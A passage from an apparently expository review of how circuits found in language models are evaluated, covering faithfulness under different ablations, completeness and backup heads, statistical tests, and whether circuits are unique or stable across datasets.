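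They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. If the IOI task includes working out that a name should come next, zero ablation is appropriate. If the task takes that as given and is only to choose the right name, mean ablation is better. This explains well why two replacement values can lead to different circuits without either being wrong. But it doesn't justify variation caused by the order of averaging or the number of prompts used to compute a mean. Neither has anything to do with what the task is, so a score that depends on them is fragile.

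### Does a higher score mean a better circuit?

A score that shifts with the method might still rank circuits correctly, which is what matters when choosing among several candidates. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by comparing circuits of equal size, so that none had the advantage of containing more of the model.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first, faithfulness, compares the output probabilities of the full model, $p_M$, with those of the ablated model, $p_S$, in which only circuit $S$ is intact:

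$$\text{faithfulness}(S) = -\mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so a score nearer zero is better. The second score, $Q$, is the percentage of the circuit's answers that match the full model's, including its mistakes, on a separate set of prompts. On one task, where the answer must be a year later than a given one, $Q$ is instead the percentage of answers that are valid. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the lower $Q$ has the higher faithfulness.

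Geng and colleagues generated candidates with four discovery methods. ACDC ablates edges in turn and discards those with little effect. Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, which takes much less compute than patching each one, and EAP-IG refines the estimate by taking several steps. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the errors in these estimates mainly to nonlinearities later in the network. The table covers four tasks, including IOI. Each cell gives the percentage of pairs misranked and, in brackets, the wrongly favoured circuit's average shortfall in $Q$, in percentage points.

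| Discovery method | Faithfulness under resample ablation | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The 13.2 to 24.4% in the first column is less serious than it may seem because many of the misranked pairs are probably close to ties. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference for counting a pair as misranked. They used only 100 test prompts, each run with three different sources of replacement activations, so a deficit of one point amounts to one prompt. The EAP-IG circuits also had high averages, at 98.07% on IOI and 99.70% on the task about years.

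Serious mistakes are rarer. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other faithfulness scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities. There were 15,948 comparisons between discovered circuits across the three ablations and four tasks. The worse circuit scored higher on all three measures in 1,354 of them. In 144 of those, or 0.9% of all comparisons, it was at least five points behind.

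A more basic objection is that calculating $Q$ also requires ablating everything outside the circuit, which Geng and colleagues always do by resampling. "Behaviourally worse" therefore means worse *under resample ablation*. The second and third columns compare one kind of ablation with another, and after the Tracr example it would be surprising if they agreed. Only the first column compares results under the same kind of ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being the mechanism the model uses, and that they have shown a failure to rank behaviour, not a failure to identify mechanisms.

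They blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. Ablating the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's own heads, which may then behave differently than in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits that differed in $Q$ by at least half a point. They restored some of the ablated connections to their values in the intact model, without changing either circuit, and checked whether the better circuit now had the higher faithfulness. They tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts.

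Some of these sets were large enough to restore most of the model, and the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed. The more persuasive cases are the 60 in which restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough to flip the ranking. But with so many attempts and such similar circuits, some rankings would flip by luck. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how many. The experiment does show that the ranking can depend on a small part of what the researcher inserted outside the circuit.

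### Scoring many circuit sizes at once

Discovery methods often produce a ranking of edges instead of a single circuit, and the researcher decides how many to keep. Mueller and colleagues designed the circuit part of MIB to compare methods without depending on that decision. They define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ deals with the problem of different floors. Suppose the second prompt has the opposite answer, and the logit difference is 4 for the full model and −4 with everything ablated. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 has covered half the distance, so $f = 0.5$. The simple percentage used for IOI would give it 0%.

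MIB measures $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, measures how well a method finds parts that help with the task, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, and 0 is best. If $f$ is 0.5 for half the circuit sizes and 1.5 for the other half, CPR is 1, as it would be for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5.

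Both scores weight large circuits heavily. Circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of the range, although these are the ones a person could hope to understand. A method that recovers nothing until it includes half the edges, and then improves steadily, gets a CMD of 0.75, which is roughly what random circuits score.

Good methods do far better than that on IOI. A version of EAP-IG scored 0.03 in GPT-2 small. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, Mueller and colleagues found a best CMD of 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Patching every edge exactly didn't always beat estimates that take less compute. On IOI, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. This may be because it used fewer examples in Qwen 2.5, or because the effects of removing edges one at a time don't predict the effect of removing many together.

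A competition later in 2025 attracted eight new methods from three teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. Averaging the edge rankings of four methods gave the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small (2.43). Discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data worked well for CMD.

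A CPR of 2.43 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits recovered more than twice the full model's effect. Such circuits might be useful to someone looking for parts that improve performance, but they don't reproduce the model's behaviour faithfully. The table of results also gives one version of EAP-IG a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma 2. These scores must come from different circuits, because if $f$ averages 3.20, CMD must be at least 2.20. Presumably one set of circuits contains the edges that help most, while the other includes strong edges of either sign. Because both scores appear beside one method's name, a reader could easily attribute them to a single circuit.

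*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding parts with a negative effect, because including those parts lowers $f$ and moves it away from 1. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual parts. But the penalty makes sense for a claim about the whole circuit, because a circuit with the negative name movers and too few of the ordinary ones doesn't behave like GPT-2 small.

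The choice of score can reverse a comparison. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares circuits from its new method, JUNTALEARNER, with those from MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JUNTALEARNER did much better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92.

### What a high score establishes

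A high score shows that a circuit is sufficient under a particular ablation. When the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit output their averages over three-name prompts, the model still prefers the right name by an average of 3.10. So those heads don't need to carry prompt-specific information for the model to do most of the task, on average. This is a substantial finding about a network with 144 heads, and a random 26 of them would explain its behaviour poorly.

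The finding doesn't cover what the ablation leaves in place, such as the MLPs and the information that a name comes next. It also doesn't imply that the circuit works on any given prompt. A score well above 100% is evidence of a mismatch between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, not of an especially good circuit.

The faithfulness score also doesn't identify the best account of the model. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and had 13 heads, half as many as the circuit they published. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the published circuit's was off by 0.46. Faithfulness alone would therefore favour the simpler circuit. They kept the other heads because the simpler circuit stops behaving like the model once further heads are ablated in both the circuit and the model.

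## Completeness: is anything left out of the circuit?

To find out whether a circuit leaves anything out, Wang and colleagues remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then check whether the two still score alike. Let $M$ be the model, $C$ the circuit and $F$ the average score on the task, which for IOI is the logit difference. The circuit is complete if the incompleteness score

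$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K \subseteq C$. When $K$ is empty, this is just the faithfulness gap, which was 0.46 for IOI. Larger sets test whether the model has other parts that keep the behaviour going once parts of the circuit are gone.

### Two heads that can each supply the answer

Suppose a model has two heads, A and B, and either one can supply the right answer by itself. The model scores 1 if it answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A researcher proposes {A} as the circuit.

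| Heads removed | Full model | Circuit {A} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful because it and the model both score 1. But with $K = \{A\}$, the circuit's score drops to 0 while the model's stays at 1, so the incompleteness score is 1, the worst possible.

Testing heads one at a time would not have found B. Ablating either A or B alone leaves the full model at 1, so a researcher might well conclude that neither head matters.

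Redundancy also complicates the opposite question, which is whether a circuit contains parts it doesn't need. In the circuit {A, B}, removing B changes nothing, so B looks superfluous. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the researcher to remove other parts first. A circuit is minimal if, for every part $v$, there is some set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ that makes the minimality score

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

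large. With $K = \{A\}$, removing B takes the score from 1 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit.

All 26 heads of the IOI circuit passed this test, but Wang and colleagues set a low threshold, accepting any score of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. With all four S-inhibition heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and restoring any one of them raises it to between 0.43 and 1.01. Two of the backup name movers barely pass. With the other name movers and the negative heads already ablated, ablating either one lowers the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

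### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check for missed copies, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, they found other heads that now promoted "Mary". They kept the eight strongest that didn't already belong to another class, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the rest, two copy both names equally and two attend mainly to "John".

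This compensation is called self-repair, and it isn't peculiar to IOI. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write that McGrath and colleagues explored it further in 2023 by ablating whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads while several models read ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect (DE), which is what its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components, and defined

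$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and resample ablation reduces it to about zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

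Self-repair can happen without a reserve component compensating for the one removed. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies the other components' outputs. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

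Self-repair can also occur when a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit behave like this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of the name movers to these two heads. The backup heads therefore explain only part of why the model did so well without its name movers.

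Niels and Iván, who criticised these measures in a post on the forum LessWrong, note that the completeness definition requires a circuit to include backup heads, but that one can argue either way about whether it should. The backup heads do little on ordinary IOI prompts, so an explanation of how the intact model produces "Mary" could leave them out, but a developer who plans to edit a name mover needs to know about them.

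The word "backup" is somewhat misleading, because Rushing and Nanda observed these heads moving names in ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the heads began moving names on IOI prompts too.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is only a limited problem for circuit discovery. They argue that a few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head usually still stands out when later components compensate for part of its effect. They accept that repair can be complete on narrow tasks, and IOI comes close, with its 5% drop.

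### Searching 67 million subsets

For 26 heads, there are $2^{26} = 67{,}108{,}864$ possible sets $K$. Scoring each on 100 prompts, in both the circuit and the model, would take over 13 billion forward passes. That might be feasible for a model as small as GPT-2 small, but each extra head doubles the number of passes, and a circuit of 1,000 edges has $2^{1000}$ subsets.

Wang and colleagues instead tried ten random sets of heads, each class of heads in turn, and sets built by a greedy search. The random sets and the classes gave small incompleteness scores for the published circuit and much larger ones for the simpler 13-head version.

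The greedy search built each set one head at a time, choosing from ten randomly drawn candidates at every step. It found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference (the faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence). One set contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mixed heads from different classes, Wang and colleagues could not tell what the circuit was missing. The 13-head circuit had similarly large scores under this search, so the larger circuit's extra heads gave no clear advantage on the hardest test.

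The definition requires a small score for *every* $K$, so a single set with a large score shows that the circuit is incomplete. The largest score may be higher than 3.09, because a search that adds one head at a time can easily miss a pair that matters only together. The algorithm printed in the appendix also picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which isn't necessarily the head whose removal most widens the gap between the circuit and the model.

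### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A and B are a problem because they form an OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides circuits into three patterns according to how several inputs affect a receiving component. In an AND gate, the component needs all its inputs. In an OR gate, any one is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

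Their measurements for two-input gates show why the direction of patching matters. The table gives the receiving component's effect on the output as a KL divergence.

| Inputs left intact | AND | OR | ADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.65 |
| only the first | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| only the second | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| neither | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Noising starts from the top row and removes one input. The effect nearly disappears for AND, halves for ADDER, and hardly changes for OR. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one input, which has a clear effect for OR and ADDER but almost none for AND.

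Chen and colleagues therefore run a discovery method in both directions. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. The table largely follows from this labelling, so it illustrates the scheme more than it confirms it. The labels are also reliable only if the two circuits are about the same size. If one is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the other misses, and the method will label them wrongly. An XOR gate, where two inputs cancel each other, doesn't fit the scheme.

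The analysis explains why repeated runs of a method like ACDC produce different circuits. When ACDC reaches an OR gate, it discards the first edge it tests because the other still works, then keeps the other because nothing else is left, so the surviving edge depends on the search order. When Chen and colleagues combined both directions, the circuits they found varied less between runs.

They judge completeness differently from Wang and colleagues. They remove the whole circuit from the model and measure the damage, on the theory that a model without the relevant parts should fail. Removing a 200-edge IOI circuit that EAP had found by noising left GPT-2 small with 68% accuracy. Removing one of the same size left 49% if it was found by denoising alone and 46% if it was found using both methods, so denoising provided nearly all of the improvement. Noising still helps with faithfulness, because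 circuits found only by denoising reproduce the model's behaviour much less well.

The damage done by removing a circuit is a poor measure of its completeness, though. Removing one input edge is enough to break an AND gate, so removing a circuit that omits the gate's other inputs can do just as much damage as removing one that includes them. In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues found that ablating only the first MLP of GPT-2 small reverses the sign of the logit difference on IOI, so a "circuit" containing nothing else would score very well by this measure.

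Chen and colleagues prefer the newer score because the older one is unstable when a researcher samples only a few sets $K$. For ACDC circuits, the older score averaged 1.1 over five sets, with a standard deviation of 1.6. But the original definition concerns the largest gap, not the average one. Their better evidence is that the older score, averaged over 30 sets, was 0.3 for the combined circuits and between 1.2 and 1.6 for those from the three standard methods.

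Combining noising and denoising may still miss backup heads. An OR gate describes inputs that are both active on the clean prompt, but a backup head is mostly inactive there, so denoising restores little and noising removes little. A researcher has to ablate the name movers first and then search again to find such a head, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Counterexamples to the three measures

A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal while containing parts that contribute nothing. In an example by Niels and Iván that uses zero ablation, the model adds the outputs of node A, which solves the task, and two other nodes, which always output −1 and +1 and so cancel out.

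| Circuit | Score | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {A, −1, +1} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A} | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, +1} | 0 | no | no | yes |

The two constants cancel, so the model would work equally well if both were removed. But removing only one makes the sum wrong, so each appears necessary under the minimality test. The test would need to remove groups of nodes together to show that both are unnecessary.

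The circuit {A, +1} counts as incomplete, but removing +1 makes it complete. This happens because the definition of completeness includes faithfulness as a special case, so anything that makes the circuit perform badly also makes it incomplete.

The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If the two constants form a single node, removing that node has no effect, and the full model is no longer minimal. Splitting the node in two makes the model minimal again, although the computation is the same.

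This problem depends largely on zero ablation. Under mean or resample ablation, both nodes would keep their constant values, so neither would look necessary. The problem returns if the nodes carry opposite signals that vary between prompts. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this, since they push the same logits in opposite directions.

### Five statistical tests

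Even with a better definition, someone has to decide how small the gap must be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a statistical question. Each of its tests starts from a null hypothesis, a statement treated as true unless the data make it implausible.

They applied the tests to two Tracr circuits and to four circuits researchers had found in trained models. Three of those four are for IOI, naming a later year ("greater-than") and Python documentation ("docstring"). The fourth, an induction circuit, continues repeated text, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

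| Test | Null hypothesis | To pass, the test must | Discovered circuits that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on 40 to 60% of inputs | not reject it | none |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | not reject it | induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant one, in over 90% of comparisons | not reject it for any edge | induction, docstring |
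| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | reject it | all four, for some sizes of random circuit |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | reject it | all four against circuits drawn from outside it; all but docstring against circuits drawn from the whole model |

Both Tracr circuits passed the equivalence, independence and minimality tests. A circuit passes these tests when the data do not reject the null hypothesis (the caption of the published results reverses this). A circuit could therefore pass because there was too little data, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often that happens.

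The independence test comes closest to testing completeness. The IOI circuit failed it, meaning that scores from the edges outside the circuit still vary with the full model's scores. This is evidence that the circuit leaves something out, but the missing part could be as simple as a bias toward some names. Such a bias could make the two sets of scores rise and fall together even if the edges outside the circuit can't do the IOI task.

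To test minimality, Shi and colleagues estimated how much an irrelevant edge matters by adding a random path to the circuit, assuming it was irrelevant, and measuring the effect of removing one of its edges. By this standard, the IOI and greater-than circuits contain unnecessary edges. About 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

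This seems to contradict the finding by Wang and colleagues that every IOI head is needed, but the two tests treat redundancy differently. Shi and colleagues remove one edge from an otherwise intact circuit, so in {A, B}, where either component is enough, they would call B's edge unnecessary. Wang and colleagues would remove A first and conclude that B matters. Some of the IOI edges judged unnecessary may therefore belong to backups, and pruning those would make the circuit smaller but less complete.

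Sufficiency is a much easier test, and the discovered circuits did well on it. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues also tested the same two circuits for partial necessity. Oddly, when they ablated by swapping in activations from a similar prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the circuit. They conclude that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality, which is another reason to distrust damage as a measure of completeness.

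### Counting omissions when the true circuit is known

In GPT-2 small nobody has the correct list of parts to compare with. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers for which they do. Most of these start from a model compiled by Tracr, whose weights look nothing like those of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to use the same circuit:

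1. They match each head and MLP in the compiled circuit to one in the new transformer.
2. They replace a matched component's activation in both models with its value on another input, and penalise the new model if its output differs from the compiled model's.
3. They replace the activation of an unmatched component in the new model, and penalise any departure from the right answer.

They also train the model to do the task normally. The third step matters because an earlier method without it produced models in which components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

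Omissions are easy to count when the true circuit is known. If it has 10 edges and a method returns 12, of which 8 are correct, the method has missed 2 edges and wrongly included 4. Gupta and colleagues score a method's whole ranking of edges instead of the edges selected at one cutoff. Their measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen true edge above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random ranking gets 0.5. This score is good for comparing methods, but it doesn't measure how many edges a particular published circuit is missing.

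On the 16 models in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which nodes to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown a clear difference between the two. Plain EAP did poorly, while the difference between EAP-IG and ACDC was not statistically significant. The 16 models have unusually small gradients, perhaps because the team trained them to perfect scores. This may put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they wouldn't have elsewhere.

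These models are also easier than real ones in the respect that matters most for completeness, because hidden backups should be rare. The second training step would penalise any unmatched head that restored the original answer after a swap. The collection's IOI model has one stage each for detecting the duplicate, inhibiting it and moving the name, with no backup stage. A method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on GPT-2 small, but success wouldn't show that it can find backup heads.

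Whether even these known circuits appear complete depends on the ablation method. When Gupta and colleagues used mean ablation, only components inside the circuit affected the output. When they used zero ablation, some components outside it did too. They suggest that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but also that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a later benchmark built on these models, which covers 84 circuits and labels the role of 163 components. The AI agent under test receives the circuit and has to explain what each part does, so the benchmark doesn't test whether anything is missing from the circuit.

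### What a completeness claim has to specify

Checking whether a circuit is complete requires knowing which behaviour it is meant to explain. For IOI, the behaviour might be preferring "Mary" to "John", or it might be choosing "Mary" from the entire vocabulary. A complete circuit for the second behaviour must also include the parts of the model that determine that a name should come next.

The inputs matter because a different prompt can trigger other computations. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the extra mention. The original prompts had no such mention, and Wang and colleagues say this behavior is beyond the scope of their analysis.

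A completeness claim should also state which units the researcher could have left out of the circuit. The IOI experiments kept every MLP active, so at best they could produce a complete list of *heads*. The claim must also specify the ablation method, since this can determine whether a component with constant output counts as necessary.

Researchers usually can't try every $K$, so they should also report the search they used and the largest gap it found. A testable claim about IOI might read, "On prompts from these 15 templates, with all MLPs running and mean ablation over three-name prompts, greedy search found no set of heads that separated the circuit from the model by more than 0.5 in average logit difference." This claim is false for the 26 published heads, because the search by Wang and colleagues found a gap of 3.09.

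## Would a different circuit pass the same tests?

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for IOI that passes every test so far. Calling it *the* circuit still implies more than those tests measure. It implies that no substantially different circuit would pass too (uniqueness) and that another sample of prompts would have led to roughly the same circuit (stability). Readers usually also take it to imply that the circuit is particular to IOI, so that damaging it should not affect the model's arithmetic (specificity).

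A circuit can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a discovery method that returned the same 26 heads regardless of the data would be perfectly stable, but many other circuits might pass the same tests, and the 26 heads might play no role in IOI.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used exhaustive search to test whether an explanation is unique. They call an explanation identifiable, a term from statistics, if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards.

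Researchers use two strategies to find explanations. Some look for a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. Others start from an algorithm and search the network for activations that play the role of its variables, often using DAS. To check a match, they change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and see whether the two outputs agree.

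Their first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough that they could run every subgraph with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right.

They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. Suppose, to invent a simple case, that a neuron adds its two inputs. Where the researcher draws the line between "off" and "on" decides which gate it is:

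| Inputs | Activation | On above 0.5 (OR) | On above 1.5 (AND) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A reading must be consistent, meaning that the gates in one layer determine the values in the next. A neuron that could be read as either AND or OR must be OR if the only other neuron in its layer computes AND, because two ANDs cannot distinguish the inputs 0, 0 from 0, 1. But if a third neuron computes OR, both readings are consistent. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 each.

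Starting from the algorithm did not identify a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues tried two ways to compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks for "A without B" and "B without A", and accepts either. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity may be part of the cause. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

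These counts somewhat exaggerate the problem. The search for circuits did not require minimality, so circuits that differ only by one useless connection were counted separately. It also did not test completeness, which would rule out circuits that omit a redundant route to the answer. Stricter tests would eliminate many rivals, but not always all of them. In Niels and Iván's example with the two constants, two circuits passed all three tests.

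### From "the circuit" to "a circuit"

The argument against claims of uniqueness runs as follows:

1. To call a subgraph *the* circuit for a task is to say that the model does the task this way and not in some incompatible way.
2. The evidence is that the subgraph passes certain tests.
3. Incompatible subgraphs pass the same tests.
4. So the tests give no reason to choose this subgraph over its rivals, and "the circuit" is unjustified.

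Méloux and colleagues established the third step only for toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits for IOI in GPT-2. Their method learns which edges to keep and sets all the others to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The first circuit had 1,158 edges and the second had 1,289, out of roughly 32,500. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, while two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers found 20 such circuits in all. They also found a circuit with just three edges, and none of the three was essential, because the search could find another good circuit whichever one was excluded.

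They conclude that GPT-2 normally contains several mechanisms for IOI side by side, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. But one of their measurements is hard to reconcile with this. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, the model preferred the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance. Either the 96 edges the two circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off.

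I suspect that the search, which could turn 32,500 edges on and off, assembled a working mechanism that the intact model never uses, much as DAS found a direction that the layer 8 MLP doesn't use. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help test this. Either way, a perfect score was not enough to single out one circuit.

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may only need to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which are built on different quantities but make the same predictions.

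That is a good defence of the claim that this circuit predicts the model's answers on these prompts, but a poor defence of the claims an auditor would like to rely on. Two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, whereas two circuits may give the same predictions on the prompts tested so far and different predictions about what will happen after someone edits a head. An auditor who ignores the components outside one circuit is assuming that none of the other circuits that pass the same tests matters.

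### Does the circuit change with the data?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample. Let $S(e, x, x')$ be the effect of patching edge $e$ on one pair of clean and corrupted prompts. A discovery method averages this over the dataset,

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_i')$$

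and keeps the edges with the largest effects. The selection can turn a tiny difference into a visible one. If the cutoff is 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 in one sample and 0.099 in another will be in the first circuit and missing from the second.

They studied EAP-IG and related methods on three tasks, including IOI, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. To measure how much the circuits depended on the sample of prompts, they created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, and reran circuit discovery on each. They also paraphrased prompts, varied the noise used to corrupt them, and changed settings such as whether to aggregate by mean or median. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 80 have a Jaccard index of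 80/120, or 0.67.

The circuits changed substantially under nearly all of these variations. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects only for IOI in GPT-2 small. Even these effects varied greatly between prompts, and the gradient estimates added more variation. Variation between prompts is a smaller problem than the unstable circuits, because an average over enough prompts can still be steady. If a paper publishes the circuit from a single run, readers can't tell which edges a second run would have kept.

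But circuits with different edges can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a random series of words, then the first few words again, and has to continue the series. They made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands and one with a mix. They ran ACDC three times on each version for each model, which produced 75 circuits.

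The circuits for rarer words were larger and contained edges that the others lacked. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuits on each other's words, these extra edges helped with words from every frequency band, so their presence doesn't show that the models have a special mechanism for rare words. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most versions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same frequency band also produced different edges that served the same function.

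A failure to find a difference could mean that the test is too weak. To check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in these models. In the Pythia models, it could still miss accuracy advantages smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026.

When scoring a circuit, some researchers keep every outgoing edge of each of its components, not just the edges that the discovery method selected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which would have hidden the differences between circuits.

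Chen, Jin and colleagues found nearly separate circuits rather than a shared core, perhaps because their search penalised overlap, while ACDC could find the same edges each time. The models and tasks also differed. Ordinary reruns may well vary around a common core that a search can avoid if it penalises overlap.

### New wording and misleading overlap

Changing the sentence is a harder test of a circuit than changing only the words in it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, both circuits worked in only 3 of 21 pairs.

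Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model reads a list of objects in boxes and has to say what a particular box contains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

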